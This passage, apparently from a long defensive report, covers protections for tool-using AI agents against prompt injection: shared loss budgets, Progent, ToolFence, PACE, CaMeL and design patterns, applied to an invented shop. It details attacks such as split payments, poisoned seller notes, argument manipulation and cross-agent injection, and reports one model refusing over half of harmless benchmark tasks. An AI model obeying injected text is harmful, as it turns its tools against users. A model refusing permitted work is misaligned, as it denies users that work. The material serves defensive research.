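| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The 48-fold figure follows from the setup, which kept the company's limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew from 50 agents to 1,000. The loss grew 20-fold, in proportion to the number of agents. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably have a higher limit. Still, companies can add agents much faster than they review their limits, and a per-agent limit would not warn them that the possible total loss had grown.

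Two other tests compared the shared budget with simpler measures. In one, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into payments small enough to pass the per-call cap. With only per-agent limits, the full amount went through. With the shared budget, $459,000 still went through, however finely the attackers divided the transfer, because two half-sized payments use as much of the budget as one full-sized payment. At a charge of 52 cents per dollar, a $250,000 budget covers about $481,000 of payments, so the attackers seem to have taken nearly all of that.

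The other test used a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late. By then the price alert was over and the agents had already done their buying. The shop would have the same problem if it relied on a daily report of refunds.

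### When the charges are wrong

A shared budget works only if the charges against it are set well. Mohammadi found that charging half the correct amount made the company exceed its limit in 32 percent of runs. This is roughly as expected, because half the correct charge is 26 percent of a purchase's value, barely more than the average loss of 25 percent. Using the whole budget would therefore produce an average loss just under the limit, and bad luck would often push the actual loss over it. Charging four times the correct amount was safe but useless, because only 5 percent of the proposed value went through. When the correct charge is uncertain, it is better to charge too much, because staff will notice refused orders but may not notice an undercharge until the money is gone.

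Mislabelled actions did more damage. When attackers passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge, they got about $1 million through, and the company exceeded its limit in 77 percent of runs. Mohammadi's design tries to prevent this by taking the label from the tool and the service it calls, not from the agent. It charges any action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. Someone still has to write the list of labels correctly, and a mistake in it affects every agent.

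Correlated losses are the hardest to deal with. The same event that makes many agents buy may also make their purchases harder to undo, for instance if every company tries to cancel orders with the same supplier. Mohammadi simulated this by lowering the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent during the price alert. A purchase then lost 75 percent of its value on average but still counted against the budget at 52 percent of its value. If such purchases filled a $250,000 budget, the average loss would be about $360,000. The company exceeded its limit in 59 percent of runs, but its accounts didn't show this.

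Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the program detected the alert almost immediately. With a delay of five steps out of 50, the company still exceeded its limit in 39 percent of runs, and a delay of 10 steps was no better than never detecting the alert.

For the shop, the most likely shared cause is an injection that many copies of the agent read, such as a note from a marketplace seller that appears on thousands of orders. Mohammadi looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two sets of agent tests, τ-bench and AgentDojo. AgentDojo (2024) measures whether agents finish their tasks and whether planted instructions hijack them. Mohammadi examined 35 planted instructions, each encountered by at least 20 agents working on different tasks. On average, 84 percent of the agents exposed to the same instruction took the same type of outside action, such as sending something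 or making a payment. The lowest share for any instruction was 48 percent.

These figures suggest that agents reading the same text often act alike, so a designer shouldn't estimate the worst case as if each agent failed independently. They don't necessarily mean that 84 percent of agents obeyed the attacker, because some may have sent a message as part of their own task. The simulation's other numbers are a less reliable guide to practice, because Mohammadi chose the recovery rates and demand, and nobody has yet run the system in a real company.

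### Starved customers and drained budgets

Once a budget is used up, it blocks legitimate requests as well as an attacker's. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's limit allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14 percent of those during it. After the budget ran out, routine purchases had to wait until the next period. Doubling the budget left more room for purchases, but the company then exceeded its limit in up to 33 percent of runs.

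*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents. Its spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3 percent, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded. The paper reasonably attributes the refusals to the policy working as intended, but its figures don't show how many of the refused requests were worth paying for.

An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose. Four lookups of five records each would empty the shop's bucket of 20 records, which takes 24 seconds at 10 calls a minute. Two such lookups an hour would then keep it almost empty. The attacker would still get at most 100 records in eight hours, as intended, but the support agent could help hardly anyone else that day.

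The shop can make the budget harder to drain by limiting each customer to a share of it. If no account can use more than 5 percent, the attacker needs at least 20 accounts to use it all. In Mohammadi's test with split payments, a 5 percent limit for each agent reduced the attackers' takings from $459,000 to $200,000. The company's limit was not exceeded even when 40 agents worked together.

Separate budgets for separate kinds of work also help. When one workflow went rogue, the others sharing its budget completed only 48 percent of their work. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of that budget raised this to 89 percent. The shop could reserve part of its lookup budget for customers with past orders, whose accounts are harder to fake in large numbers. It could also let staff approve extra budget, as long as an attacker can't flood them with requests.

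Attackers can also tie up a budget without spending it by having an agent reserve amounts and never use them. Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire. But if the program has already sent the payment request, expiry would allow the same double spending as a timeout. The program should therefore let a reservation expire only after confirming that it hasn't sent the request and won't send it later.

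A patient attacker may take a little from each period instead of draining the budget. In a simulated campaign spread over three periods, 72 percent of the attack got through because the budget refilled each time. Adding one budget for the whole campaign either stopped work altogether or made no difference. No refilling budget can stop slow theft on its own, since the total it allows, C + rT, keeps growing with time T. An alert when a budget is nearly empty would catch a hurried attacker, but only a regular review of refunds and address changes is likely to catch a slow one, so the shop needs someone to do that review before the total gets too large.

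## Fitting permissions to the task as it unfolds

The invented shop's support agent has access to the refund tool all day, although many tickets have nothing to do with refunds. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent only needs to look up the order. But if a marketplace seller has hidden a prompt injection in a note on that order, the seller can use the agent's refund tool. A budget limits how much the seller can take, while removing the agent's refund permission for that ticket would prevent the seller from taking anything.

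### Too broad for most tasks, too narrow for some

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a broad access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A token that could only read that repository would be safer, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Any fixed set of permissions that covers both tasks is too broad for the first.

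Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much exposure fixed permissions leave. The study used 600 invented office tasks, each labeled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission is, by 27.9 percent. Also choosing permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. Both figures include needed permissions that the system removed by mistake.

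Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, but they acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. An agent may learn what it has to do only by reading an email or a web page, which an attacker may have written.

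### How Progent builds a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and changes the agent's permissions during a task. In its main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and drafts a policy. At first, the policy allows only an email search with that sender and subject.
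2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes that posts may go only to that name. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection, and the agent tries to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.
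5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, as the user wanted.

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, match patterns in text or check the length of a list, so a rule can include a per-call cap. Suppose a customer asks the invented shop for a refund on a broken mug. A rule for that ticket might look like this in Progent's notation, without the optional message for refused calls (all data invented):

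```
allow issue_refund when {
  order_id == 70012 and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 50
}
```

The agent can now refund up to $50 on order 70012 and nothing on any other order. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the agent can't change a delivery address while working on this ticket. But the conditions apply only to the arguments of each individual call, so the shop still needs a budget to limit repeated refunds.

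The shop also shouldn't rely on a model to include the cap in every policy it drafts. Progent lets an operator write fixed rules that take priority over the drafted ones. If the shop writes a fixed rule forbidding refunds above $50, no drafted rule can allow one. Fixed "allow" rules also override drafted restrictions, so the shop should use them sparingly.

### Separating narrowing from expansion

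Progent uses an SMT solver to decide which changes need approval. This is software that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A change from P to a new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refuses. Any other change is an expansion. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the model lowers the limit on the mug refund from $50 to $30, no such call exists. If it raises the limit to $80, a $60 refund is one. Replacing order 70012 with order 70013 is also an expansion, even with a lower limit, because the old policy allowed no refund on order 70013.

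The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever text the drafting model has read. The solver doesn't judge whether an expansion is sensible. The operator can send expansions to a person, refuse them all, approve them all or set a different policy for each tool.

This check answers an objection to an earlier version of Progent. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the model updating the policy reads the results of tool calls, so an injection in those results could cause it to loosen the rules. In the May 2026 version, whoever approves expansions would also have to accept the change.

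### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

Shi and colleagues tested the May 2026 version on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, with injections in the results of tool calls. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten types of agent. They used gpt-4o both to run the agent and to draft the policies, and they automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user.

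With Progent, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped all of them.

These results provide little evidence about the solver, because its decisions had no effect when every expansion went through. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent without any updates. When a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

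Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval, but the share of tasks needing approval could be higher because a task can have several updates. If each task had five updates, and each update independently had a 6 percent chance of being an expansion, the user would have to approve at least one expansion in about 27 percent of tasks.

The share may also be higher in real work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill in a certain file can predict from the start that it will read the file and then send money. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require replanning, and they average seven steps and 33 tools. An earlier version of Progent lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it was hard to write accurate policies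 for so many tools.

A low attack rate can also mean the agent did very little. *Conflux* (2026) points out that an agent that never attempts a consequential action passes AgentDojo's security test, even if nothing limits its authority. Attack rates are therefore informative only alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

### When the first policy is wrong

The solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it can't detect that the first was too broad. Noyan tested two models that predict permissions from a description of the task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23 percent of tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted unnecessary permissions on 42 percent and withheld necessary ones on 11 percent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable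 system should withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and neither model achieved this at any setting. The test set had only 100 tasks, all from one fictional company.

Support tickets pose another problem for Progent, because its guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that attackers can only plant text in what the agent reads later. At the shop, the request is the ticket, which a stranger wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than anyone intended. The false warehouse notice might well lead the drafting model to allow address changes on every order.

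The shop's program should therefore base the first policy on facts that the ticket's text can't alter. It could use the customer's login and their choice from a menu, such as "refund" or "change of address". An attacker can choose any item, but the policy would cover only their own orders, and the fixed caps would still apply.

### Harm through text and through allowed tools

Progent restricts tool calls, so it doesn't prevent attacks that only change what the agent writes. For example, a seller's note might lead the support agent to give a customer the phone number of a fake refund line. Progent also can't stop an attacker from steering the agent toward one legitimate option over another, such as when two hotels both fit the user's request. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

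Attackers can also misuse a tool that the policy has to allow. In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The policy must permit a payment, but the account number is unknown until the agent reads the file. If an injected message elsewhere contains the attacker's account number, the agent may send the expected amount there instead. A rule that checks only the tool and the amount would allow this payment.

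Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, address this by controlling where each argument comes from. A model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, but no outside text, and lists the permissions the task needs. Each permission has a limit on the number of uses and treats every argument in one of three ways:

- The argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
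- It must come from a certain part of a certain tool's output, such as the account number in the bill.
- The agent may choose it freely, because the choice isn't sensitive.

Ordinary software checks these conditions before each call. If the task needs a permission that is not on the first list, a separate model reviews the proposed call and can grant it. At the shop, a customer's request to send a parcel to 4 Mill Lane would fix that address for the task. If an injection in a seller's note then led the agent to try 9 Dock Road, the check would block the call.

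With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. On ASB with Llama 3.3-70B, attack success fell from 45.4 to 5.1 percent. Without the checks on where arguments came from, it fell only to 24.0 percent, so these checks accounted for much of the improvement.

A separate test added the checks one at a time to see how many unauthorized calls each would let through:

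| Checks in force | Unauthorized calls accepted, AgentDojo banking | Unauthorized calls accepted, ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% | 89% |
| Tool and source of arguments | 85% | 80% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 45% | 40% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 6% | 0% |

None of these combinations refused a legitimate call. The drops in the last two rows are large partly because Li and colleagues added test calls designed to reuse an old permission or to use one at the wrong stage. The table is good evidence that the checks work, but not of how often attackers try such calls.

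All five unauthorized calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on the source of an argument can catch this. ToolFence was much weaker against AgentLAB, a set of attacks that spread an injection over several records so that the harmful call looks like a necessary step. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 percent of these attacks succeeded, versus 76.3 percent without a defense.

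### PACE and the cost of tracing data

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks each call just before it runs, but it combines two kinds of check. The first traces where the data in the call came from and looks for a path from untrusted text or protected data to a harmful action. The second works out what the call would do, such as which resource it would change, and compares that with what the user's request authorized.

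The table shows the results on AgentDojo for the type of attack that worked best against each model:

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, PACE | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. In a smaller test on 30 cases, an automated attacker that kept revising its injections succeeded in 21 cases without a defense and in none with PACE. With so few cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11 percent.

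The comparison also included Progent, whose worst attack rates on MCPTox, where attackers write the tool descriptions, ranged from 8.8 to 46.4 percent, depending on the model. PACE's stayed below 3 percent. Progent gives the tool descriptions to the model that drafts the first policy, so an attacker who writes them may be able to influence that policy.

Tracing data was too strict on its own. In a test on part of the benchmarks, it cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 76.8 to 13.6 percent on AgentDojo and from 66.7 percent to zero on AgentDyn. The version of PACE that produced the results above therefore runs some calls that the tracing check would block, if the user's request authorized them. This makes the agent more useful, but PACE's mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version that never does this. Even the less strict version completed only 33.3 percent of the AgentDyn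 tasks in the partial test, although its completion rate fell by less than three percentage points on the full benchmark.

### Elastic least privilege

Progent's permissions can last until the end of the task, even if the agent needs them for only a minute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026, proposes charging the agent for the time it holds them. JASON, a group that advises the US government, had already proposed charging for risky access in a 2004 report. It suggested tokens for intelligence staff, each representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document for one day.

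The proposal for agents has five parts:

- The **baseline** is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The **envelope** is the most that the agent may request without a change in its owner's policy.
- The **ceiling** forbids certain operations and combinations outright, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.
- A **lease** is a temporary permission, for up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the paper's example.
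- The **budget** pays for leases and refills like a token bucket. When it runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws every leased permission.

Each permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading a repository, 3 for writing to it and 9 for changing its settings. Each minute of holding a permission uses budget equal to its weight times a factor that rises as the agent gets closer to the ceiling. In the example, the factor is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 for an agent with two. Repeated requests raise this rate further. The agent sees how much budget each option would use and can return a permission early to save budget.

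The budget limits exposure, which is the total weight of the leased permissions multiplied by how long the agent holds them. Let b be the budget at the start of a period of length T, r the refill rate, and Δ any extra credit that the owner approves. Then:

exposure in time T ≤ b + rT + Δ

With the example's budget of 600 units and refill rate of 5 units a minute, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units. That would be enough to read 15 extra repositories for the whole hour, or five if the cost factor is 3 throughout.

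This bound holds however the model behaves, but it depends on four assumptions. Every way the agent can act must go through the credential issuer, the baseline must respect the ceiling, the labels for properties such as "sensitive data" must be correct, and the issuer must be able to withdraw permissions promptly. The first is the hardest to satisfy. For example, the accounting would not have included the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

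### A coding agent with a budget

The paper illustrates the proposal with a coding agent whose user has 48 private repositories, maintains one public repository and contributes to another. The agent first has to fix a failing build. It leases read access for 1.5 units a minute, finds the fault after six minutes, and then leases write access too, for a combined 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it finishes and returns both permissions, having spent 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

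Later, the agent summarizes public issues, one of which contains an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent leases read access to one private repository a minute. It then asks for permission to open a pull request, a proposed code change that would expose the code publicly. The ceiling forbids this because the agent has already read untrusted text and private data. The remaining budget doesn't cover a lease on the ninth repository, so that request goes to the owner. About 10 minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight private repositories after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

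In this example, the ceiling stopped the theft. The budget limited how long the agent could read the code, which reduced exposure but didn't limit the harm the agent could do in that time. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so if it had another way to send data out, the time limit would have taken effect too late. The paper recommends putting any permission whose misuse can't be undone under the ceiling, or requiring approval for each use.

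Elastic least privilege is still a proposal. The figures come from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make the behavior easy to see. Nobody has shown that agents would respond to the costs, and the October rerun of ToolPrivBench gives some reason for doubt, since one model often used powerful tools even when it could see their privilege levels.

A strict ceiling would also stop the invented shop's support agent from replying after any lookup, because the agent has all three Rule of Two properties. Giving up the lookup permission before replying wouldn't help, because the session stays marked as having read private data. The shop could decide that a customer's own orders don't count as sensitive when the agent is replying to that customer, but that would be reasonable only if the row policy reliably keeps everyone else's orders out of the session.

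## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The hypothetical shop's support agent reads a stranger's ticket and then decides which tool to call. Systems such as ToolFence and PACE check that call after the model proposes it. A developer can also build the agent so that outside text can't affect which calls it makes.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. This principle also covers replies, because a reply can leak data through a link or contain text that hijacks another agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six design patterns gives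 up some flexibility.

### The six patterns

An **action selector** picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. The results never return to the model, so an injection in a seller's note on the order has no effect.

Under **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software runs only those calls. If a user asks an email assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address, and an injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call.

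**Map-reduce** suits large numbers of documents. A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns an answer too limited to carry an instruction, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. If the shop sorted 500 overnight tickets this way, a malicious ticket could change how it was sorted but not how the other 499 were.

Willison (2023) proposed the **dual-model** pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing what they contain. Suppose a customer attaches a letter with a new address. The privileged model can have the quarantined model find the address, which the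 software stores as $ADDRESS. The privileged model then passes $ADDRESS to the address-changing tool, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call.

**Code-then-execute** extends this idea to a whole program. The model writes code that can call tools and quarantined models, and the software then runs it on the untrusted data.

**Context minimization** removes text that the model no longer needs. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message, including the instruction, before the model writes a reply with the quote.

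| Pattern | What an attacker can still influence | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Which listed action runs, if the attacker writes the request | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan-then-execute | The contents of planned calls, such as the text of an email | Steps that depend on an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | The answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that require reading documents together |
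| Dual model | The values in the variables, such as a false address | The planner's ability to react to what the text contains |
| Code-then-execute | The values, and which of the program's branches runs | Responses to anything the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimization | The first step, such as the database query | Replies that refer to details of the request |

Like Progent, plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern and code-then-execute all rely on a trustworthy request, because the planner has to read it.

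### What a SQL agent loses

One of the paper's ten case studies is the free-form SQL agent, which reads its query results and rewrites its queries until it can answer the question. It also writes Python code to analyze the data and draw charts. An injection can arrive in the user's question or in any database field an outsider can fill in. An attacker could use it to steal or change data, overload the server, or run code in the Python interpreter.

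The main remedy is to keep the query results away from the model:

1. The model reads the question and writes both the SQL query and the Python code.
2. The database runs the query.
3. The Python code processes the rows and produces the answer or chart, without any model reading them.

If the model doesn't see query results, an injection in a delivery note can't influence its actions, but the model also can't judge whether the data answers the question. Suppose the shop's manager asks which warehouse sent out the most broken mugs, and the model searches for returns marked "broken", but staff write "damaged in transit". An agent that saw the empty result could look up the return reasons staff use and try again, but this model produces an empty chart.

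A wrong answer can be harder to spot than an empty one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested code-then-execute on questions about industrial equipment. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar request instead. The program calling it had been set in advance, so it sometimes carried on with the wrong data.

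The software could safely return a little information to the model, such as the number of rows, because a number can't contain an instruction. *Kaer* (2026) describes a similar compromise for teams of agents. When a step fails, the planner receives a fixed template about the failure and can make a new plan, but the template leaves out most of what the agents found. The unsolved tasks typically required those details, such as the location of a data source.

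Hiding the results doesn't protect against a malicious question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also run the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but the code can still reveal private data in the answer, so the agent still needs the database role and row policy to keep that data out of the query results.

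### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, implements code-then-execute and adds checks on where data came from. For the customer's letter, its privileged model might write a program like this (all names invented):

```python
letter = read_attachment(ticket_id)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new address", letter)
change_address(order_id=70012, address=address)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from the letter, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. Before each tool call, it runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions, so developers can write whatever rule a tool needs. The shop's policy might refuse an address from an untrusted source unless the customer has confirmed it.

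These labels address a weakness in the dual-model pattern. The quarantined model can't call tools, but an injection in the letter could still make it return the attacker's address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that his earlier proposal had this flaw and praises CaMeL for providing strong guarantees without relying on more AI. His main worry is that people have to write and maintain the policies.

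### CaMeL's results

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's original results, in which only one attack succeeded in 963 AgentDojo trials with o4-mini-high. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran every agent under CaMeL without policies, so the only protection came from fixing each program in advance.

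| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Completion rates fell much less for the two newest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because the newer models are better at planning for several outcomes. Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Excluding the refusals, its rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the benchmark's attacks aren't adapted to the model, as a determined attacker's would be.

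CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when its policies are turned on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models in *The LLMbda Calculus*. It completed about 67 to 71 percent of tasks without policies and 37.5 percent with them. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning before reading untrusted text was generally enough to stop it.

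Two studies from November 2026 tested CaMeL against new attacks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote policies that required sensitive arguments, such as recipients and amounts, to come from trusted fields. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.0 to 1.3 percent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 95.3 to 13.3 percent, so attacks probably succeeded less often partly because the agent did less. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in which CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5 to 2.5 percent and completed 27.5 percent of tasks.

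These completion rates, from 13 to 84 percent, come from different models, tasks and policies, so a developer can't use them to predict how CaMeL would perform at the shop. They do suggest that a developer should try strict policies on real tickets before relying on them.

### Later criticism of CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's labels. Suppose a secret account balance determines whether a program runs a line that changes a variable. If the program skips the line, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL adds the label only when it runs the line. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and the labels don't cover the retry loop. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether a policy blocked it, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

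Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its security. Its planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. With its checks on, the agent completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Injected text can also reach a planner when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, but the coordinator put the summary, which included the injected text, into its instructions to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the injected text as part of the request and added a step to send the email.

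They stopped all such attacks in their benchmark by sending outside text through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. GPT-5.5's completion rate then fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent. The shop has the same weakness if a delivery note from the support agent becomes part of the courier agent's instructions. The shop's program should pass the note as a separate field to print on the label.

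Fixed programs also work poorly for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window and pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, versus about 5 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the leading models' performance.

### Controlling the action but not its arguments

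A fixed plan controls which tools an agent calls, but the arguments may still come from untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose plan contains only commands to find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 90 cases around this weakness. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the order record supports a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a false claim that the marketplace's policy adds a $175 repair cost to such refunds. If the agent believes this, it pays $1,074.99. A refund was the correct action, so a check on the agent's choice of tool doesn't catch the overpayment.

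Such text may contain no instruction for a filter to detect. One filter in the study reduced the success rate of attacks that stated a new goal from 15.0 to 2.4 percent. For attacks that misstated a fact, such as the authorized amount, the rate fell only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent. The study also tested Progent and another system that restricts tool calls, each with two models. Together they blocked only 11 of 173 harmful calls, all by checking a call's arguments.

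An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included closing such notices. At the shop, a plan might issue a refund if a photo shows a broken mug and pass the ticket to staff if it doesn't. A photo of someone else's broken mug would lead to the refund without any injection.

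Sometimes the user has asked the agent to follow the untrusted text. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' system, the user wanted the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had approved this use of the file in advance, and withdrawing that approval would have also blocked the user's genuine payments.

### How patterns and caps work together

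A cap doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so it limits the damage in all these cases. Suppose an attacker has a $500 order at the invented shop and wants to keep both the goods and the money. The table shows the most the attacker can get from one ticket (all figures invented):

| | No cap | Cap of $50 per refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses its calls as it goes | $500, in one refund | $500, in ten refunds |
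| The plan allows one refund | $500, in one refund | $50 |

Neither limit reduces the loss on its own. The plan limits the number of refunds and the cap limits the size of each one, so with n planned refunds and a cap of c, the most that one ticket can cost is:

loss per ticket ≤ n × c

This holds only if the attacker can't influence n. Here the attacker writes the ticket, so the plan, like the first Progent policy, has to come from the customer's menu choice rather than the ticket's text.

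Loops can also let an attacker increase n, the number of actions a plan takes. An assistant that notifies a user's regular collaborators about a vacation can't know in advance how many emails to send, so its plan needs a loop. If the shop's plan issued a refund for every damaged item on a customer's list, a list of 40 items would produce 40 refunds. The program should limit both the number of refunds and the size of each one.

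The attacker can also send ten tickets about the same order and get $50 for each, so the shop still needs refund budgets for each order, each customer and the whole day. Fixed plans make these budgets harder to exhaust. If a seller's injection appears on thousands of orders, agents that are only looking up parcels can't spend the day's refund budget, because their plans contain no refund.

A developer who uses CaMeL could put the $50 cap in the refund tool's policy, since the policy has access to the amount. The shop should also keep the cap at its separate enforcement point, so that a bug in the interpreter can't disable both checks.

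### Choosing a pattern for the support agent

The shop's agent should combine an action selector with context minimization because the customer's ticket is the least trustworthy text it reads. A CaMeL planner would treat the ticket as the user's trusted request, so it would protect the agent from malicious text in sellers' notes but not in the ticket. The agent also handles only a few kinds of request and rarely needs a new plan.

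Beurer-Kellner and colleagues choose the same two patterns for a furniture retailer's support chatbot. In their design, the software compares the customer's message with a list of approved requests and carries out the one that matches. They also consider a filter that rejects messages on unrelated topics, but an attacker can get past it by adding a question about furniture.

At the invented shop, the agent could handle a ticket in five steps:

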